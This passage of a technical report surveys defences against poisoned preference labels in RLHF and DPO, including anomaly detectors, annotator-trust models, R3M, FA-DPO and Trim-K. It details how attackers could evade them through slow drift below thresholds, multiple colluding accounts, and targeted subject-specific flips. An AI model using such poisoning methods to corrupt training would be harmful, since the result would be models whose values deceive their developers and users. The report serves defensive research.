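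Behfar and Mortier report detection results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When they compared attack types, the AUC peaked highest, at about 0.8, for attackers who enlarged their updates, but it later fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. For backdoors it settled at about 0.65 to 0.7. For slow drift, where attackers add a small bias in every round, it was usually between 0.3 and 0.45.

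An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because malicious cases tended to look more normal than honest ones. A developer who knew this in advance could reverse the score, but that would ruin detection of the other attacks. The result is consistent with the slow-drift calculation, in which ten small harmful updates all stayed far below the threshold.

Their method still compared well with the alternatives. When only a fifth of devices took part in each round, its AUC against backdoors was about 0.75 to 0.9. A detector that tracked updates over time fell to about 0.55, and one based on unusually large updates levelled off at 0.65 to 0.7. Comparing several models can therefore provide information that a single model's history does not.

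The experiment was small, with 100 simulated devices, 20 rounds and a handful of short prompts. Further tests with only 5% of devices malicious, each repeated with three random seeds, gave inconsistent results. In one run with three models, slow drift produced by far the largest distances and the detector isolated two models, while enlarged updates stayed below the threshold. With five models, backdoors stood out in only one of the three runs. The low scores for slow drift are therefore only suggestive.

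The measure also differs from KL divergence because it combines the distance between the models' parameters with the difference in their losses on a shared test set. Two models can have quite different parameters and give nearly the same answers, or have similar parameters and give very different answers to a few prompts. The devices also sent model updates, which carry more information than an annotator's labels.

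### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested the rejection rule. Blagoev and colleagues used KL divergence as a penalty, while Behfar and Mortier used a rejection threshold with a different measure of distance. The attack studies used preference labels but did not discard updates that moved the model abnormally far. A direct test may exist elsewhere, but this report's case against the rule rests on the mathematics of KL divergence and on these related experiments.

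A direct test would compare at least three ways of training the same model on the same mix of trusted and untrusted labels: accepting every update, rejecting updates by KL divergence, and rejecting the same number at random. The random version is needed because discarding data changes training even when the data is chosen at random. If the KL rule did no better than random rejection, measuring KL divergence would have no benefit. The test would also need runs with only honest labels, to measure false alarms, and several kinds of attack, including slow drift and rare triggers. Trusted people or reliable automatic checks would have to score the final models, and some test prompts would have to contain the trigger.

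## Estimating which annotators to trust

A developer can record who supplied each label, try to estimate how often each annotator is right, and give more weight to labels from the more accurate annotators, instead of measuring how far each batch moves the model. The developer could calculate these accuracies by counting correct labels, but that requires knowing which response is better in every comparison. A vote weighted by accuracy would give the best guess at the better response, but the accuracies are unknown too. Several methods therefore estimate both together.

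### Finding the answers and the accuracies together

Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. It starts from a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the current guesses.
2. Recompute the guesses, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.

In the second step, each annotator's choice multiplies the odds that the chosen response is better by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator is right. This assumes that annotators make their errors independently. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. If the first picks A and the others pick B, the first contributes a factor of 9 for A, and the other two together contribute $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ for B. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be the better response,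 even though B won the vote.

The method has to estimate these accuracies. Over many comparisons, the best annotator agrees with the majority vote 82% of the time and the others 76%, so the first round still favours the other two when they both disagree with the best annotator. But the second step produces probabilities, and the next round counts partial agreement with them, so the estimates keep changing. With unlimited comparisons, it takes five rounds before the method starts to side with the best annotator in such disagreements, and the estimates then move slowly towards the true 90% and 60%.

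A confusion matrix replaces the single accuracy with a table of how often an annotator gives each label for each true preference. It can describe an annotator who calls too many comparisons a tie, or one who lies. If an annotator is right only 10% of the time, their vote for B multiplies the odds that B is better by 1/9, which makes it strong evidence for A.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines the idea with the Bradley-Terry formula. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write the probability that annotator $k$ prefers A to B as

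$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1 - q_k)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two items and $q_k$ is the probability that the annotator reports their judgment faithfully. With a gap of 2.2, an annotator with $q_k = 1$ picks A 90% of the time, one with $q_k = 0.5$ picks it half the time, and one with $q_k = 0$ picks it 10% of the time. Crowd-BT ranks a fixed list of items, whereas RLHF needs a reward model that can score responses nobody has compared.

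### Believe, ignore or reverse

Hosseini and colleagues train such a reward model and give each annotator a trust value $\alpha_k$ between −1 and 1:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

A positive value means the annotator tends to prefer responses with higher rewards, and zero means their labels are unrelated to the rewards. A negative value means they tend to prefer responses with lower rewards, so training counts their labels in reverse.

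Three annotators label the antibiotics pair from earlier. The reward model already scores A 1 point higher than B, and earlier comparisons have settled the trust values. The honest annotator marks A, while the careless one and the liar both mark B. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the gap towards A (positive) or B (negative).

| Annotator | Label | Trust | Push with equal trust | Push with signed trust |
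|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 1 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Careless | B | 0 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Liar | B | −1 | −0.73 | +0.27 |
| Total | | | −1.19 | +0.54 |

Ordinary training would move the reward towards B. With signed trust, the liar's label supports A exactly as strongly as the honest one does.

Training learns the trust values from the same labels. Each label changes the annotator's trust by an amount proportional to

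$$\big(y - \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta r)\big)\,\Delta r$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with a trust of 1. The liar's first label for B therefore pushes their trust down by 0.73 units, and if they keep contradicting the reward model, it eventually becomes negative. A careless annotator pushes it up about as often as down once it reaches zero, so on average it stays there.

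All of this assumes that the reward model is roughly right. If every reward and every trust value changed sign, the formula would give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether the annotators are all honest or all lying. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting all rewards at zero. Every annotator then has equal influence on the first step, and the larger group sets its direction.

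### Tests with simulated liars

Hosseini and colleagues first tested whether the learned reward pointed in the right direction. They chose a true reward and simulated four annotators, each of whom labelled a separate set of 256 comparisons. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three honest annotators and one liar, but the wrong direction in every run with one honest annotator and three liars.

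When the reward model started with large random values instead of zeros, three honest annotators and one liar produced the right direction in only 36% of runs, because the first trust updates favoured whoever happened to agree with the random rewards.

A second test covered all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into honest, careless and lying groups, with 100 runs of each. The method succeeded about 99% of the time when honest annotators outnumbered liars, performed close to chance when the two were equal, and learned the reversed reward when liars outnumbered honest annotators. Careless annotators had little effect on where the method switched from success to failure, although many of them could make the switch less sharp.

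The researchers then trained simulated robots with three honest annotators and one liar. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, signed trust reached about 85% success, against 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all labels alike, stayed near zero. RIME, which looks for suspect labels without using annotators' identities, reached about half the success rate of signed trust. On a running task, signed trust scored about 800 and RIME 570. Signed trust's advantage shrank when a careless annotator replaced the liar.

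A liar can be more useful than a careless annotator. In a walking task with two honest annotators, two careless ones and one liar, the score after 500 comparisons was 533. Replacing the liar with a third careless annotator lowered it to 263. The liar also helped in two of the other three matched tests, but the benefit disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each setting had only five runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

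Hosseini and colleagues also compared signed trust with a version of the Dawid-Skene approach on the same reward model. The Dawid-Skene version learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for signed trust. This suggests that how a method represents reliability affects training, even when both methods can describe honest, careless and lying annotators.

These liars were an easy case because they opposed the true reward on every subject. When the simulated liar was honest part of the time, the method learned a trust near zero or slightly positive, so it ignored that annotator's labels or gave them a little weight instead of reversing them. It still found the right direction. None of the experiments involved a language model.

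### Reliability in language-model training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply confusion matrices to preference data for language models. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It estimates the probability that each is the true preference $t$ from

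$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that preference is overall, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label $y_j$ when the true preference is $t$. The method then re-estimates the confusion matrices from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the figures settle. An annotator's reliability score is their average accuracy over the three true preferences.

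RGPO discards the comparisons it classifies as ties and trains on the others with DPO or a similar method. It gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With the scaling coefficient in the paper's formula set to 1, a comparison that splits five equally reliable annotators three to two gets a weight of about 0.51, which is more than half the 0.88 it would get if they were unanimous.

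RGPO can use the confusion matrix to reverse a consistent liar's label when it estimates the true preference. But reliability scores in the agreement calculation can't be negative, so there the same label counts slightly in favour of the response the liar chose.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, combining RGPO with three training methods. RGPO improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and method. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

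Most of the Llama improvement came from estimating reliability. Without the agreement weights, the win rate was 45.4%. With the weights but no reliability estimates, it was 42.5%, lower than with plain DPO. RGPO also classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an equal vote, so part of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful comparisons. Removing the comparisons that annotators felt least confident about gave a win rate of 45.2%.

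The datasets contained ordinary disagreement, and the researchers did not add malicious annotators. The results therefore support using annotator identities to clean up preference data, but they don't show how well this protects against an attack.

Reliability scores can also mislead. Most MultiPref annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to annotators having labelled very few comparisons. A developer who banned everyone below 0.4 would therefore mostly remove annotators with too few labels to judge.

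### Annotators who lie to get their way

An annotator may lie when it helps produce the model they want, but reliability models treat lying as a fixed habit. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

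They use a two-annotator example to show that existing methods fail this test. Suppose the first annotator values only brevity and the second only warmth. Response A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while response B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are truthful, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so a method that maximizes total value chooses A. Now suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Their reported value for A falls to 0, so the totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and the method chooses B. The lie raises the first annotator's satisfaction from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0.

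In the worst case, one such annotator can make the policy almost worthless to everybody else by claiming to strongly prefer some quality that nobody cares about but that their favoured response has a lot of.

An annotator can exaggerate even with binary labels, for example by choosing the same side every time instead of 70% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the limiting case in which annotators can misreport which response they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In that case RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule, so the ability to exaggerate is an important part of the problem.

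Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives annotators no incentive to lie, can do $k$ times worse than the best policy in the worst case, measured by average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which says that when there are at least three options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed options. Following one annotator gives a very bad result if all the others want the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be bad.

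Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie. It estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, takes the median of each reward weight across annotators, and picks the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. Suppose five annotators put weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on caution. If the last one claims a weight of 100, the average jumps from 0.52 to more than 20, but the median stays at 0.5. Claiming a low weight could lower the median, but this annotator wants to raise it.

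Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the most an annotator can gain by lying is $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$. Here $d$ is the number of weights, $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, and $\kappa$ is smaller when those comparisons cover the possible policies well. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The bound on lost satisfaction has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

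where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, which means eight times as many labels in total.

The guarantee holds only if rewards are weighted sums of known qualities and policies can combine those qualities in any proportion. Real responses often can't combine qualities so freely. For example, a very short answer can't also be very thorough. The method is supported only by proofs, so how well it would work on a language model is unknown.

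Truthful annotators can also have bad intentions. If an annotator wants the model to give dangerous advice and honestly reports that preference, a strategyproof method will count it. The median limits the influence of a few such annotators, but only because they are a minority.

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts annotators' weights over time so that those who give honest feedback earn more influence or pay in the long run. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A bonus is also unlikely to deter someone who receives a larger bribe to lie.

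### Where the assumptions fail

Confusion-matrix methods need several people to label the same comparisons. With three labels per comparison, a fixed budget covers only a third as many comparisons. Signed trust doesn't need these repeated labels because all annotators share one reward model. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the rewards and trust values, apart from the overall sign and scale, but their proof does require overlap. The developer must also keep a record of which annotator gave each label. HelpSteer2 doesn't publish annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in.

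An honest majority is plausible in a professional workforce, but much less safe to assume among anonymous users, because one person can open many accounts.

Crossing that boundary makes signed trust more harmful than ordinary training. Suppose six honest annotators each prefer the good response, A, in 90% of comparisons, while one attacker runs seven accounts that each prefer B in 90%. In ordinary training the two sides nearly cancel, and with a 50–50 reference model and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 47% of the time. If signed trust fully adopts the majority's direction, it also reverses the honest labels, and the policy gives A only 10% of the time.

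Annotators who collude can mislead the method with even fewer people. The Dawid-Skene calculation assumes that annotators make errors independently, but two accounts under the same control can make identical errors. In a group of three, those two accounts win every vote. Starting from the majority vote, the method would then rate both as perfectly accurate and the honest annotator as unreliable.

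A developer can use comparisons with known answers to tell honest annotators from liars, even without an honest majority. If the developer inserts five of these comparisons, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting most of them wrong, and a liar who is right 10% of the time has the same chance of getting most of them right. Each account is checked against the known answers separately, so seven lying accounts are as easy to identify as one.

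*Users as Annotators* (2025) considers questions with known answers infeasible with anonymous users and instead proposes showing them responses from two models, one of which is known to be better. Users who regularly prefer the weaker model's responses are probably poor annotators. The better model won't give the better response every time, so this method needs more labels than questions with known answers do.

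A targeted attacker can still pass both tests. If an otherwise 90% accurate annotator reverses 2% of their labels, all on one subject, their overall accuracy falls only to 88.4%. They keep a high trust value, so their false labels count almost in full. A separate trust value for each subject could help, but would require enough labels from each annotator on each subject. Hosseini and colleagues leave this for future work.

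An annotator's accuracy can also change over time. Someone who gives 1,000 honest labels at 90% accuracy and then reverses the next 50 still has an overall accuracy of about 86%. Measuring accuracy only on recent labels would reveal the change sooner, but each annotator's estimate would then be based on fewer labels.

### When filtering changes the values

Honest annotators can look unreliable too. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues checked two public datasets for inconsistent ratings, which they defined as the same person's scores for similar items differing by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the typical annotator was inconsistent on 37% of pairs of similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the figure was 56%. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100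 on different occasions.

Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the two halves contributed equally to the average, removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the full 13.19-point gap as the effect of filtering.

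A filter that seems to remove noise can therefore make the model stricter about harm. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, because the ratings of someone who scores almost everything close to 100 can't vary much. In that case, the filter would favour strict annotators without selecting better ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by screening annotators for those traits. They did not establish whether filtering improves the reward model. Consistency is also poor evidence of honesty, since an annotator who always prefers the worse response is consistent.

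Whether removing these annotators is legitimate depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment, those who provide evidence about facts, and those who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A developer can reasonably give less weight to someone who often gets medical facts wrong. But if the annotators are there to represent the public on what counts as harmful, giving less weight to those who disagree with the majority defeats the purpose of consulting them.

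## Training on preferences that may be corrupted

A developer who doesn't know who supplied each label can't estimate each annotator's reliability, but can still limit how much a suspicious comparison affects training. Most of these methods were designed to handle careless annotators. A method that works well against random mistakes can fail badly when someone chooses which labels to flip, so it matters which kind of error researchers tested it on.

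### Limiting the pull of one label

In ordinary training, a false label pulls hardest where the reward model is most confident. At the antibiotics pair's gap of 2.2, it pulls nine times as hard as a true one. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R3M that removes this imbalance. It gives every comparison $i$ its own correction term $\delta_i$, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

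$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma(\Delta r_i + \delta_i)$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A large correction can explain a label that contradicts the rewards. With free corrections, however, the model could explain every label this way and learn nothing, so R3M adds a charge of $\lambda$ for each unit of correction. The loss for one comparison is

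$$-\log \sigma(\Delta r_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

Training alternates between the corrections and the reward model. With the rewards held fixed, the best correction has an exact formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - \Delta r_i,\; 0\}$$

The reward model then takes an ordinary training step with that correction in place, so the method adds almost no computation.

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, $\ln(1/\lambda - 1)$ is about 2.2. A label for A on the antibiotics pair already has a gap of 2.2, so its correction is zero and its push stays at 0.1. A false label for B has a gap of −2.2 and receives a correction of 4.4, which raises its gap to 2.2 and lowers its push from 0.9 to 0.1. This equals $\lambda$, the maximum push for any label under R3M.

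This cap also changes how labels combine. With 90 labels for A and 10 for B, the gap settles at about 4.5 instead of 2.2. Flipping 20 of the labels for A lowers it only to about 3.1. With a 50–50 reference model and $\beta = 1$, the policy then still gives A 96% of the time, compared with 70% under ordinary training. But if an attacker flips 41 of the labels for A, B has 51 labels and the gap falls to about −2.2, so the policy gives B 90% of the time, compared with 51% under ordinary training. R3M exaggerates the majority's preference and treats honest minority labels as mistakes, which is a drawback on questions where people really disagree.

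Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with three kinds of false label. In the first, errors were random and most common when the two options were nearly equal. In the second, the simulated annotators gave too much weight to the end of what they saw. In the third, the clearest comparisons were flipped. This is the closest of the three to malice, although no attacker chose the labels to serve a goal. When about a quarter of the labels were false in this third way, ordinary training reached 9%, 21% and 8% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. R3M reached 21%, 26% and 16%, which is better but still a failure on all three robots. R3M helped much more against random errors, raising the score on the Hopper robot from 36% to 65% at the highest error rate.

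Bukharin and colleagues tested a version of R3M for DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On unaltered human preference data, they report that R3M raised the share of responses that beat the starting model's from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. Another language model judged the responses on 800 prompts, so each difference is a little under twice its standard error if the samples were independent. R3M gave non-zero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones, and the judge agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. R3M still did better when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random, but the language-model evidence doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

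### Estimating how likely each label is to be false

If flips are random and the developer knows how common they are, simple algebra can undo their average effect. Suppose 90% of honest labels favour A and a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.3$ of all labels gets flipped. The observed share for A is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. Working backwards from an observed share $f$, the honest share is

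$$\frac{f - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.66 - 0.3}{0.4} = 0.9.$$

rDPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds this correction into the DPO loss. It works only if the flips are spread evenly. Suppose attackers flip 30% of the labels in the whole dataset but 60% of those about antibiotics. The observed share for A on that subject is 42%, and the correction changes it to 30%, which is even further from the honest 90%. On a subject that the attackers left alone, the correction changes 90% to 150%, which is impossible, so training widens the reward gap without limit.

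Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the probability of a flip differ from one comparison to the next. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the policy's own implicit rewards give to the recorded label, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the estimated probability that the label was flipped. The estimate comes from a logistic regression on properties of the two responses: their lengths, how predictable the model finds them, and how far apart their rewards are. None of these properties depends on which response the annotator marked.

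If the model gives B a probability of 0.1, a label for B pushes the model towards B with a force of 0.9 in DPO. FA-DPO lowers this force to 0.40 when $\varepsilon_i = 0.1$ and to zero when $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$. When $\varepsilon_i = 0.9$, the label pushes the model towards A instead, with a force of 0.09. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a single label, whereas signed trust reverses all of an annotator's labels.

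Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip probabilities are correct, then with enough data the method learns the same preferences as training on clean labels. They also prove that the flip estimates converge quickly if the preference probabilities are correct. Each proof assumes the other's result, but neither set of probabilities is correct at the start of training. The method therefore uses what the policy has learned early in training to fit the flip estimates, then alternates between updating the policy and the estimates. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the policy's rewards were higher for the better response in 97–99% of clean comparisons with this warm-up, and in 77–85% without it.

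With 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response in 78.9% of clean test comparisons, compared with 66.6% for the next best method and 65.0% for plain DPO. On a smaller model and an easier dataset, the figures were 98.8% for FA-DPO and 62.0% for the next best method. Accuracy didn't always fall as more labels were flipped. In one series it was 67.2% with 10% of labels flipped and 70.8% with 40%, perhaps because more flips made their pattern easier to learn.

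Xu and colleagues generated the flips from the same kinds of property that the method uses, so there was a pattern to learn. They scored each comparison with a randomly initialised logistic model and flipped every one that scored above a threshold. To make the test harder, they gave the defence only the length features, but the flips still followed a rule that could be partly inferred from length.

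A malicious annotator is more likely to choose flips by subject, and subject isn't among the features. If false vaccine labels make up 0.3% of a group of comparisons that otherwise look alike, the best estimate of $\varepsilon_i$ for every comparison in the group is 0.003. A false label with a gradient weight of 0.90 in DPO would then have a weight of about 0.87 in FA-DPO. FA-DPO should therefore help against mistakes caused by certain kinds of text, such as when annotators lose track of long answers. Its results are little evidence that it would stop an attack like the one by Wu and colleagues, which needed only 0.3% of the labels.

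### Reward models that check each other

False labels are often hard for a reward model to fit, because they contradict what it has learned from similar pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a reward model fitted individual comparisons over repeated passes through Anthropic's preference data. The model fitted most of them easily, but it kept getting some wrong, and on others its loss fluctuated and its predictions were close to guesses. A policy trained with a reward model that used only the easiest half of the data to fit did better than one based on the full dataset.

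A model that selects its own training data may simply confirm its own mistakes, so the method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, uses two reward models:

1. Each model scores every comparison in a batch by the probability it gives to the recorded label.
2. Each keeps the highest-scoring comparisons. If the developer expects 40% of labels to be false, each model keeps 60%.
3. Each model trains on the comparisons that the other one kept.

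The developer also presents the comparisons from easy to hard, which stops one model from falling far behind the other and becoming a poor reviewer. The method did worse without the exchange, without this ordering, or when each model reviewed its own data.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Their method reached 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training, a gain of 9.94 points. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the gain was only 1.1 points. With no labels flipped, the RewardBench gain was larger, at 11.1 points, so some of the benefit must come from something other than removing the added flips. The original data probably contained many doubtful labels, and the easy-to-hard ordering may have helped by itself.

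Zhang and colleagues mention malicious attacks as a possible source of false labels, but they tested only random flips. A filter of this kind relies on false labels being the ones that the reward models fit poorly. Suppose honest annotators favour A by 90 labels to 10 on the antibiotics question, and an attacker flips 70% of each group. That leaves 66 labels for B, the bad answer, and 34 for A. If both reward models have learned to prefer B, each gives the labels for B a higher score. From a batch of these 100 labels, each would keep 60 labels for B and discard every label for A, raising the share for the bad answer from 66% to 100%.

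Using two or more models helps when their mistakes differ, but it can't correct a mistake they have all learned from the same data. In a reward-model ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and combines their scores, or treats disagreement between them as a warning. Bukharin and colleagues mention earlier work that used an ensemble to stop policies from exploiting the errors of a single reward model, and Zhang and colleagues describe a filter that keeps preferences on which several reward models agree. But if every model trains on all the labels, a coordinated attack will shift all their scores in the same direction, and the models will still agree. Behfar and Mortier's comparison of models had the same weakness.

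Training each reward model in an ensemble on different data helps only if the developer divides the data by annotator. Suppose four of 70 annotators are malicious and the developer trains ten reward models. Splitting the comparisons at random gives every model some false labels. If each model gets all the comparisons from a different seven annotators, the attackers can affect at most four models, and the median of the ten scores will lie within the range of the six unaffected models' scores. This requires a record of who supplied each label. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, and on a narrow subject several may have no comparisons to learn from.

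### When somebody chooses the flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, an October 2026 paper by Yang, Xu and Lai, gives the clearest comparison of random and deliberate flips. Yang, Xu and Lai also devised the label-flipping attack on DPO described earlier. They trained a simplified policy on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A fixed language model turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, and training adjusted one weight for each number. They then flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, in three ways. They chose the labels at random, chose the comparisons where a flip would shift training the most, or used their attack algorithm to select flips that together pushed the policy towards a target opposite to what the policy would learn from the clean labels.

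Their own defence, Trim-K, uses the constant gradient shift that each flip causes in this type of policy. The size of the shift is $\beta$ times the distance between the two responses' feature vectors, which the developer can calculate before training without knowing whether the label is false. Trim-K discards the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible shifts, without trying to identify the false labels. $K$ is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. The researchers also tried adding a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's weights and the reference model's.

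The table gives the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and the policy trained on attacked labels, so lower is better. This measurement is more useful than the one in the rejection rule because it measures divergence from the policy the developer wanted, but nobody can compute it without the clean labels.

| Method | Random flips | Largest-shift flips | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
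| No defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, told that 30% are flipped | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method by a wide margin against random flips, with a quarter of the divergence of undefended training, but under the targeted attack it did almost four times worse than no defence. It used the correct flip rate in both cases. The results differed because the attacker hadn't spread the flips evenly.

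Another existing method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly. It reached 1.066 under the targeted attack, nearly as bad as rDPO. According to the paper, once training starts to fit the false labels, the honest comparisons that contradict them become the ones that fit badly. Collaborative Reward Modeling selects data on a similar principle, so this result casts doubt on whether it would withstand a targeted attack, although its use of two models might help.

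Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped the comparisons that Trim-K discards. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence, because it discarded only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones. WDPO and KLDPO, two existing methods for preferences that shift between groups or over time, had the lowest divergences under this attack, at 0.103 and 0.107. The penalty came close, cutting the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 on its own and to 0.118 with Trim-K.

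This is evidence in favour of staying close to a reference model, and it goes against the pattern in most of the earlier experiments. But the reference in this experiment was unusually good because it had learned from the same comparisons before anyone flipped them. Smaller experiments on three datasets started from a reference that had not learned from the clean comparisons. With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty still helped, reducing divergence from the clean policy on the Stanford data from 0.110 to 0.043. With 5% flipped, it raised that divergence from 0.015 to 0.030, and on all three datasets every version with the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than undefended training did.

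The developer would need to know the attack's approximate size to decide whether such a penalty is worthwhile. Setting $K$ in Trim-K requires a similar guess. When Yang, Xu and Lai trained on clean data but set $K$ for a 30% attack, Trim-K produced a divergence of 0.018 solely because it discarded honest comparisons. The softer version produced a divergence of 0.007.

None of these policies was a full language model. A further test with a tiny neural network showed a similar pattern at 30% flips, with a divergence of 0.213 without a defence, 0.297 with Trim-K, and 0.115 with Trim-K and the penalty. All the results are averages over prompts, so an attack on one rare subject might not show up in them. The paper measured only distance from the clean policy, not whether the responses got worse.

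### What the guarantees promise

R3M and Trim-K both come with a proof, which can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that researchers don't think to test in experiments.

For R3M, Bukharin and colleagues consider a fixed list of prompts and responses, with $m$ prompt-response combinations in all. If at most $s$ of the $n$ comparisons are corrupted, then with high probability the average squared error in the learned reward gaps is at most

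$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C m}{n}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards and corruptions can be. The second term would be there even with clean data. As long as $s$ is no larger than $m$, corruption doesn't change how fast the error shrinks as the dataset grows, which is an encouraging result for a dataset with a few dozen mistakes.

The theorem's bound is less encouraging when attackers supply a fixed share of the labels, because $s/n$ then stays the same however much data the developer collects. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1/4, corrupting 1% of comparisons makes the first term at least 2.56. The bound then allows a typical error of 1.6 in a reward gap, which is most of the 2.2-point advantage of the good antibiotics answer. The proof also requires a fixed limit on the size of each corruption. That limit must be high to cover an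 annotator who reverses nearly every label, and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the limit rises. The theorem therefore covers deliberate corruption but gives very weak protection against determined attackers.

The guarantee for Trim-K covers any choice of up to $K$ flips among $N$ comparisons, including a choice by someone who knows about the defence. It limits the error in the training gradient to

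$$\text{bias} + \frac{K}{N-K}\,s_{K+1}$$

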